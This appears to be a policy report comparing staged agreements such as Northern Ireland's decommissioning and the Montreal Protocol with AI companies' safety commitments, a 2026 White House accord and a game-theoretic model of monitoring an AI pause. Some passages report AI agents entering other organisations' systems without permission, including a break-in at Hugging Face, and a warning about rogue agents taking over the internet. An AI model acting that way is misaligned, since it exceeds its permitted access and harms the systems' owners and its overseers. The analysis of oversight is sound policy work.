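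Two more disposals followed, in April 2002 and October 2003. Many unionists were unconvinced, partly because the commission would not reveal what it had seen destroyed. The Peace Accords Matrix attributes their distrust to the commission's limited powers, since it could verify disposal but not compel it. In December 2004 a wider deal failed when the largest unionist party demanded photographs and the IRA refused. The IRA ended its armed campaign in July 2005. That September it allowed two clergymen, the Methodist Harold Good and the Catholic Alec Reid, to watch the final disposal alongside the three foreign commissioners. The commission reported that it believed it had seen all the IRA's arms put beyond use.

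The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning never published an inventory. According to Paterson's *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, the commission said in its final report that details could encourage attacks on groups that had disarmed, and it deposited its records with the US State Department. Loyalist groups, which had fought on the unionist side, were still handing in weapons in 2010.

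Several arrangements stayed in place while the disarmament deadlines slipped. The IRA's ceasefire did not depend on the Executive, so suspending the Executive did not end the ceasefire. The disarmament commission continued to exist, and Britain kept renewing the amnesty that let people hand over weapons without prosecution. The Executive could also be restored after a suspension. The IRA risked less by disarming than the rebels in the civil wars Walter studied, because Sinn Féin was winning more votes and the British army was not waiting to destroy a disarmed IRA.

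The delay still did a lot of damage. Britain had released nearly all eligible paramilitary prisoners by July 2000, so it could no longer trade their release for weapons. The main inducement left was access to government, and withholding it deprived everyone of their local government. The Executive operated for only about two and a half of the seven and a half years to May 2007. Voters also moved away from the moderate unionist and nationalist parties that had done most to negotiate the agreement.

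### The Montreal Protocol: targets that could move

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, governments signed a convention that committed them mainly to research. Two years later, they added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke (2026) found in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that no state had withdrawn from either agreement.

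The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. But expert panels reviewed the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and the parties could then tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list. These adjustments bound every party after six months, without ratification. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could adopt an adjustment, provided that most of the rich countries and most of the poor ones voted for it. A government that joined therefore accepted that others might outvote it on the pace of the cuts. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline forward to 1996.

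The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten more years to meet each limit, and they eventually had until 2010 to stop using CFCs. China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people, stayed out at first because they expected to buy many refrigerators. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching, with equal numbers of rich and poor countries on its governing committee. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million in annual instalments to close its CFC factories, and it could reduce later payments if China exceeded its yearly limits.

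If a poor country could not meet its limits because money from the fund or technology had not arrived, it could notify the other parties, and nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties had met to consider the case. North Korea and the United States had no such arrangement when the fuel oil deliveries were late. The two timetables also made smuggling easier, because poor countries could still make CFCs legally after rich ones had stopped. In the 1990s, smugglers supplied a black market in the United States and Europe.

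The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993, unless a non-member could show that it was meeting the same limits. A country that stayed out to sell CFCs would lose most of its customers, and one that needed to buy them would lose most of its suppliers. These losses grew as more countries joined.

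The parties had to decide how to handle a country that could not keep up when Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 phase-out. A committee of ten parties examined the case, and the full membership then restricted Russia's CFC exports and tied international aid to better reporting. Russia objected to the export limits, but donors paid to close its factories and production ended in 2000, nearly five years late. The parties could also have suspended some of Russia's treaty rights, but kept that penalty in reserve.

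Verification was the protocol's weak point, since it relied on countries' own reports and had no inspectors. In 2018 scientists using data from air-monitoring stations found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after China tightened enforcement. By then, illegal production had gone on for years without appearing in the official figures.

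### Five terms and their costs

| Term | Failure it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that begin before the costly steps | Years of suspicion while inspection waits, as in North Korea | Each side reveals secrets before it has gained much |
| A default that keeps the current phase in force | A truce that lapses when talks stall, as in Gaza in March 2025 | The side that prefers the current phase can delay |
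| Simultaneous or deposited concessions | Fear of delivering first, as between Israel and Hamas | The owner can take a deposit back, so the other side may discount it |
| A body that can separate delay from breach | Late deliveries that look like bad faith, as with the reactors in North Korea | It is slow, and it needs the parties' cooperation |
| Graded penalties | Small breaches that only cancellation can punish, as between the United States and China | A party may decide that the penalty is worth paying |

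Early checks took very different forms. START I opened military bases to foreign inspectors, which was possible partly because the inspections were mutual and both sides had similar secrets to protect. The IRA would never have accepted a full inventory in 2000, but it let two outsiders into a few arms dumps 16 months before it destroyed any weapons. When a thorough check would have to wait, a limited one that starts on time may be worth more.

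Letting the current phase continue by default is safest when the next phase has a fixed start date. The START I ceilings fell automatically, so nobody could gain by dragging out talks. In Northern Ireland, the next step needed the IRA's consent, and keeping the existing terms in force meant years of peace in which the IRA still had its weapons. Negotiators who cannot fix the next step in advance may have to accept such a delay, or make the current phase gradually less favorable to whichever side is delaying.

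The inspected arms dumps resemble the deposits and conditional pledges that work better than irrecoverable contributions in Admati and Perry's model. They suited the IRA because it could see whether the Executive survived before destroying any weapons, and they did not satisfy Trimble for the same reason. When both sides owe the same kind of thing, they can instead match their steps exactly, as the United States and Russia could by cutting their missiles on the same dates. Weapons and seats in government have no common measure, and the parties in Northern Ireland argued for years over how much disarmament a place in government was worth.

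The bodies that handled delay differed mainly in whom they answered to. The START commission was made up of the two sides, the ozone committee was made up of fellow members, and the decommissioning commission was made up of foreigners appointed by both governments. None could impose a verdict, but each let the parties raise a complaint without ending the deal and gave them a reason to wait for an answer. Independence mattered most in Northern Ireland, where Paterson, a later British minister, credited it with winning the armed groups' confidence. The commission's independence also meant that unionists had to trust its report without seeing the evidence.

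Graded penalties were the least common of the five terms. START I had no penalties between complaining and withdrawing. Northern Ireland got them late, when a separate monitoring commission began reporting on paramilitary activity in 2004 and Britain withdrew Sinn Féin's Assembly funding for a year on its recommendation. Even a small penalty can help. In the four-step exchange with two-month gaps, an immediate penalty worth 5 for withholding a delivery would lower the value each party must place on the later relationship from 16.6 to 11.1. The penalty has to be small enough that the other side would actually impose it, unlike snapback.

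### Whether the parties already wanted the outcome

A sceptic could say that these agreements lasted because the parties wanted to do what they promised anyway, and that the terms made little difference. START I partly supports this view. When it took effect, the United States was already below both of the first ceilings in the table, and the former Soviet states needed to cut their warheads by only about 4 per cent to meet them too. By October 1998 those states were below the final limit on missiles and bombers, three years early. Govan said that both sides were reducing their forces "for economic reasons largely".

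The warhead limits seem to have had more effect. The United States finished only 51 warheads below the final ceiling, which suggests that it would have kept more without the treaty, or at least cut more slowly. START II also counts against the sceptic's view. Both governments still wanted smaller arsenals, and in November 2001 President Bush announced that the United States would go down to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads, well below the START II limit. The treaty failed anyway, because Russia had chosen a bad trigger for it by making its start depend on the separate dispute over missile defence.

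In Northern Ireland the parties mostly wanted peace but disagreed on disarmament. The IRA had long treated decommissioning its weapons as surrender. The terms gave it time and a way to disarm without handing weapons to the British. The terms do not explain why the IRA finished disarming in 2005 and not in 2003. The more likely reasons are political, including the outcry after a huge bank robbery in December 2004 and a murder in Belfast the following month. The authorities blamed both on the IRA or its members.

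The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence against the objection. Rich countries had good reasons to act alone, and chemical companies were developing substitutes that they hoped to sell. But China and India rejected the original deal and joined after the terms changed to include a fund for developing countries. The chemicals, the science and the goal had not changed, so the fund probably made much of the difference, although the trade limits were also starting to have an effect.

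Looking only at successful agreements leaves out those that had similar terms and failed. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had ceilings, inspections and a standing commission much like those of START I. Both sides met its limits on time in 2018. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. The United States responded by withholding data and notifications and suspending inspections, according to NTI. The treaty expired in 2026 with no successor in force.

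## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

The missile and ozone treaties set dates for each step, and each had a body that could investigate missed deadlines. AI companies' safety promises have often had neither dates nor such a body, and a company can usually rewrite its own promise without anyone else's consent. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 now has some dates, the first on 31 December.

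### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes them as notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. Among other things, the companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. That was a sensible default, but nobody had to produce the regulations, so the first phase could continue indefinitely.

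*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the low average shows that outsiders could not check whether companies kept this promise, not that companies broke it.

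At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Several never published a framework, and missing the deadline had no consequences. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of the 12 that did on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. They did not test whether the companies followed their frameworks.

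Outsiders can sometimes judge whether a company has kept its commitments even if the company does not report on them. The Brennan Center (2025) used several kinds of evidence to score companies on the eight commitments in a 2024 accord on AI and elections. One company sent it nothing, but that company's combined score still counted four commitments as met and three as partly met. Public records can be used to judge promises about public conduct, but outsiders have much less evidence when a promise concerns a company's internal security.

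### Policies triggered by a finding

Many of the frameworks are "if-then" policies, in which a company promises to add a safeguard if testing shows that a model has a particular dangerous capability. For example, the company might test whether a model could give substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to build a biological weapon. If it could, the company would have to protect the model's weights better and block such requests before releasing it. Companies can agree to this early because it requires little of them until the capability appears. But the company usually runs the test, interprets the result and sets the policy, so it controls whether the safeguard is required.

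Some triggers for moving to the next phase have worked. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies treated uncertainty as enough to start the next phase, which avoids a long argument over whether a model has crossed the threshold.

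Companies have also changed the terms of commitments that were about to take effect. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to prevent theft by employees who already had access to systems handling the model weights. Few companies could prevent such theft, so the change may have been realistic, but Anthropic made it only when the stricter standard was about to apply. In February 2026, it replaced the whole policy. The original 2023 policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders both believed it was ahead in the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

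Other policies depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the safeguards could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but the framework did not list conditions like OpenAI's.

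These clauses protect a careful company from losing ground to a careless one, but they are poor deterrents. Unlike a party that cheats in the staged exchange, a developer that drops its safeguards loses little when its rivals drop theirs too. The clauses also let one company's decision spread. If each of six companies independently had a 5 per cent chance of abandoning a safeguard in a given year, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one did, and the rest could then cite that as a reason to do the same.

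### The September statements

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace development. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. In June, Anthropic had already urged leading developers to consider a coordinated pause, according to R&D World.

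The four had not agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei's most concrete proposal was to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Giving evaluators this access was a good first step because a company can do it alone and stop if it goes badly.

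David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. Some evidence points the other way. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work, and on 28 September the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. OpenAI probably gave something up in both cases, which makes these decisions more informative than a social media post. But OpenAI alone would decide when to end the halt.

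### What the six companies owe

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pitched the Trump AI accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it, according to reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Trump signed it about a week after the dinner, on 29 September, with Musk, OpenAI's president, and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which describes four "layers". First, a company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) "during training and deployment", in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls must also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team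 makes sure the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The clause on hacking was clearly a response to earlier incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

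The accord set no dates. The White House task force that oversees it, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. The table combines the accord with the December commitments, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post).

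| What each company owes | Date | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The company |
| An external auditor, hired | 31 December 2026 | The company, which chooses the auditor |
| A published roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Anyone who reads it |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The company |
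| A meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | The company's board |
| A completed external audit | None | The auditor, reporting to the board |
| Repairs to faulty controls | None | The board committee |
| Shared standards and best practices | None | The companies together |
| Laws based on the accord | None | Congress and the president |

The accord sets no penalty for missing a date. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that the text states no consequences for ignoring it, and the December commitments are voluntary too. The accord also has no default term, so it does not require a company without an auditor on 1 January to explain the delay, set a new date or hold back a model in the meantime.

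The last row shows the accord's real second phase. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but it sets no trigger for that decision. The US-China Phase One deal left its second phase equally open. Duball reported that Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and that Congress was at an impasse.

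The bargain gives the companies their benefits early and leaves most of their own work for later. President Trump praised them on the day they signed. Earlier that day, he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If Trump had withheld that promise until the first audits were complete, the companies would have had more to lose by delaying the audits.

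AI companies still face legal risk. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A published promise may therefore become enforceable there.

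The December deadlines are easy to meet. As Rugaber and colleagues noted, the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Forming a team and signing a contract with an auditor should take only weeks. Meeting the deadlines will therefore reveal little about whether a company would act on an unwelcome finding.

### Who would notice a failure

The dates are also in an awkward order. Auditors are to be in place a month before the minimum standards they would presumably use are due. The board committees should review compliance by the day the standards are due, when few auditors are likely to have finished an audit. The first review may therefore rely almost entirely on reports from the company's own staff.

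Staff reports can fail to reach the people who need them, or those people may not act on them. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. The accord's requirement to "empower" an internal team might help, but only if the team can stop a test or take a complaint directly to the board.

What the checks will cover is also unsettled. The December statement refers to monitoring models around "critical areas", and IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reported that those areas had not yet been fully defined. One company might include its models' ability to speed up AI research while another kept to the three areas that the accord names as examples, and both could claim to comply.

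How much an audit should reassure outsiders depends largely on the auditor's independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors and calls this gap in oversight a "giant loophole". Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for assessors, but the concern is sound. Suppose an outsider thinks a company's controls are 70 per cent likely to work, and that any auditor would pass working controls 95 per cent of the time. If a strict auditor would pass faulty controls only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the outsider's confidence to 96 per cent. If an auditor afraid of losing the client would pass faulty controls 70 per cent of the time, a pass raises it only to 76 per cent.

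### A stronger order for the same commitments

The companies could keep all four layers but rearrange them. The schedule below keeps the agreed dates where possible. The later dates are illustrative.

| Date | Step | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Teams and auditors in place, with a published list of critical areas | In Gaza, each side chose its own meaning of "linked to demilitarization" |
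| 31 January 2027 | Shared minimum standards, and written rules on what auditors may see | North Korea refused sampling that it had never accepted in writing |
| 31 March 2027 | Auditors record which controls each company already has | North Korea's full inspection waited for years behind a construction project |
| 30 June 2027 | All six companies give their first full audit to a neutral holder, which releases the main findings together | Israel and Hamas each wanted the other to act first |
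| 31 July 2027 | Board committees respond and set a date for each repair | Clinton's letter set no date after which a late reactor counted as not completed |
| 30 September 2027 | Government and companies report on which steps should become law, and the commitments continue until a law replaces them | The US-China Phase One deal had no trigger for phase two |

The most important change is to hold the board's main review after the audit. The committee could still meet in January to check that the outside auditor has enough access, but it would judge compliance only after seeing the auditor's findings.

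A company that published a critical audit alone could lose customers and attract lawsuits while its rivals kept quiet. If a neutral holder collects all six reports and releases them together, no company has to go first. To keep one late company from delaying everyone, the holder should publish whatever it has 30 days after the deadline and name whoever is missing. It could withhold details that would help hackers, much as the decommissioning commission in Northern Ireland kept its inventory of weapons secret.

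Missed deadlines need graded consequences, because the only severe response now available is to denounce the accord or replace it with regulation. A company could promise in advance to explain any delay publicly within a week. After 30 days, an independent panel would decide whether the delay was excusable, for example because an auditor had withdrawn over a conflict of interest. If it was not, the company would hold back its next more capable model until the audit was complete. This penalty is small enough that a panel might use it, but without a law, the company could still refuse to accept it.

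The schedule may also be too slow. Amodei warned in September that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. If he is right, audits in June could be too late. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could start work before anyone finishes the shared standards, and they could watch models that companies use internally before release. Their work would be a limited check that starts early, like the inspections of the IRA's arms dumps.

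### Companies outside the accord

Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 and 2024 commitments. This matters partly because they supply computing power to other developers. Anthropic has a computing deal with Amazon, for example, so an auditor studying who can access Anthropic's models might need Amazon's cooperation.

Companies that stay out of the accord can still face some scrutiny. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to let the government test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August, several companies accepted a separate voluntary framework, under which they can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. A person familiar with the briefing said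 officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that determine which models the framework covers (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

The August framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would exclude the Chinese models that most worry US officials, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some American developers of open-weight models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

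The Montreal Protocol gave outsiders a reason to join by restricting trade with them. The accord has no such provision, but government agencies and large customers could require a recent audit from any developer before buying its models. This would reach companies that never signed and give signatories a commercial reason to finish their audits on time. Smaller developers might need a cheaper audit, or the requirement would help the largest firms keep them out of the market.

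How much non-signatories matter depends on what the signatories have promised. An internal safety team costs a large company little, so it can afford one even if its rivals have none, but slower development costs far more. Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only as much as their companies' lead over China allowed.

### What competition law allows

The four layers raise few problems under American competition law, because each company can adopt them alone. The text begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A joint promise to slow down is riskier, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to delay their products can look like an agreement to limit supply.

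Good intentions may not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. White House approval would not guarantee protection either. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies that had propped up petrol prices had no immunity, even if officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it.

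The regular meetings on shared standards therefore need limits. The companies can discuss how to test a model for hacking ability, but they should avoid agreeing on release dates or exchanging commercial plans. An independent body could write the standards and hold the audit reports, so that rivals would not see one another's secrets. Companies that want to go further can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, although its answer would not stop a private lawsuit. They can also ask Congress for an exemption.

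Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He is probably right about audits and embedded evaluators. Antitrust law gives companies a better excuse for not agreeing on a common limit to how fast they develop AI than for not setting a date for an audit.

### The case for leaving commitments flexible

Rules for AI can go out of date quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House task force report. A test that reveals a dangerous ability in one model may be far too easy for the next, and a company that had committed to running that test would spend money on a useless check. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, argued that developers also need freedom to improve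 their models' safety.

Flexibility also helped get the accord signed. Within days, the companies committed to outside audits, which Congress had failed to agree on. If the first draft had included penalties and fixed audit dates, some of the six might have stayed out, as Microsoft and Amazon did. Agreeing on principles in September and leaving the dates for December was reasonable, provided the dates follow.

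Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", given the recent hacking incidents. Park's ceasefire study is another reason, though a weak one, to be cautious about open terms. The history of if-then policies points to a more specific danger, that a company will revise a promise just when it becomes burdensome to keep.

AI companies could adopt a simpler version of the ozone treaty's procedure for adjusting targets. A company could strengthen a safeguard immediately. To weaken one, it would have to publish the change 90 days in advance, along with the auditor's opinion of it, and could not apply the change to a model already in training. If Anthropic had followed such a rule in May 2025, it could still have narrowed its security standard, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old one.

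## Why waiting becomes riskier during an AI pause

Unlike the companies' promises, a pause would stop companies from building more capable AI, and a government that stopped its own companies would want its rivals to stop theirs. Suppose two rival governments agree to a pause and both obey it. Neither trains a more capable model, so the gap between their best systems stays the same. But chips keep arriving in both countries' data centres, so a government that secretly restarted development in the third year would have far more compute than if it had restarted in the first month.

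In an AI pause, the danger grows even while everyone complies. This shortens the response window, which is the time a party has to detect and answer a rival's secret breach before it becomes decisive. Danger can also grow during a ceasefire if armies rearm, but the other side can often see the rearming or treat it as a breach. In the staged exchange described earlier, longer waits only made later benefits count for less, but in an AI pause they also make cheating quicker.

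In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how fast the window shrinks and when an agreement stops being worth keeping. In the model, the pause starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. From that point, development at full speed would take another 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

### How the follower catches up

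In Gan's main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader has already developed:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, which Gan puts at 10.6 per cent. If the gap starts at 100 units and the leader stops, the follower at first gains about 13 units a month, nearly 11 of them from diffusion. Once the gap shrinks to 10 units, diffusion adds only about one unit a month, and the follower relies mostly on its own research.

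If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed a and the gap started at G, the follower would catch up in ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, or about 16 months with the figures above. Gan's answer is shorter, at 12 months, because the follower's research speeds up as its models improve and its compute grows. That is still twice the follower's original six-month lag.

During the pause, neither country does capability research or adopts new methods, so the gap stays at 100 units. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The rate at which the follower could do its own research therefore doubles each year, from 2.4 units a month at the start to almost 10 after two years. Catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

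Robert Powell's model of shifting power, described earlier, deals with a similar danger, but in his model one state openly grows stronger. During an AI pause, the leader's visible lead does not change, so it is a poor guide to how much time the leader has left.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China in AI at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, give some independent support for a six-month lag. Its *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

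### What each government could gain

Gan then asks whether the two governments would choose to pause. Each values its country's survival at 1 and full strategic control over the outcome at 4. If both develop more capable AI or both pause, each expects half the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one does and 40 per cent if neither does. Developing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

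| What happens | Calculation for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaches and the other does not answer | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both governments prefer a shared pause to a race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so they race. Monitoring can change this because a government that discovers a breach in time will restart its own programme. Restarting is then worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, so its threat to restart is believable.

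Both countries have a good reason to keep waiting, because their safety research continues during the pause. In Gan's separate simulations of AI risk, a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. That falls to 27 per cent if both countries observe a 12-month pause, and to 2.3 per cent if they observe a 36-month pause. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If it doesn't, the risk is still 79 per cent even after a 24-month pause.

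### The two bounds on monitoring

Let m be the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make while a breach was under way, and w the response window in months. The chance that a breach escapes detection throughout the window is e^(−mw). A country that breaches gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time, while compliance pays 2.5. So it complies only if

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

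This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or m ≥ 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will join unless a monitored pause is worth at least as much as a race, so 2.5 − 27m must be at least 1.0, and m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The two bounds on m meet when w is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breach reduces each country's payoff by more than the pause adds over a race.

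The table assumes that the leader can restart immediately, so the window equals the catch-up time.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Average wait for a finding (months) | Value of the pause after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 19 | 1.04 |
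| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breach, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

Deterrence in this sense is weak protection, because at the minimum level of monitoring a breach would escape timely detection 68 per cent of the time. A country still would not gain on average by breaching, since a successful breach is worth only 0.7 more than compliance and a detected one is worth 1.5 less. But a government that feared a successful breach would want a higher chance of detecting it in time. To cut the chance of escape to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to make 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times the highest rate that either country would pay for.

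### What would move the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

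If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could probably last its full term. Gan's pause is due to last 36 months, and a breach begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ended.

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's illustration, this lowers the chance of catastrophe during a shared pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent. The pause is then worth 2.6 to each side, so a breach is less tempting and both sides will pay more for monitoring. A window of 5.44 months is then enough. The gain disappears if the extra inspections make monitoring 27 per cent more expensive.

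A pause can't last as long when the rivals are more equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months if it began cheating at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would let such an agreement begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so the result depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is worth 12 months of full-speed progress, but not at all if six months is enough.

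The United States and China may be closer to equal than the leader and follower in Gan's main example. That follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so China has about 14 per cent as much as the United States. If Chinese researchers use their chips as productively as American ones do, Gan's results for closer rivals put the last supportable month between 2.5 and 8. This comparison is rough because it uses national totals rather than the compute held by each country's leading developers.

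### How far to trust the dates

The payoffs are assumed, and Gan acknowledges that the calibration is illustrative and that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates also depend on how dangerous governments think AI is. With the much higher risks from the simulations, a leader that discovers a breach would at first rather keep waiting than join such a deadly race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research makes a race less deadly over time, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If unrestrained development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the pause is worth so much less that cooperation fails almost immediately.

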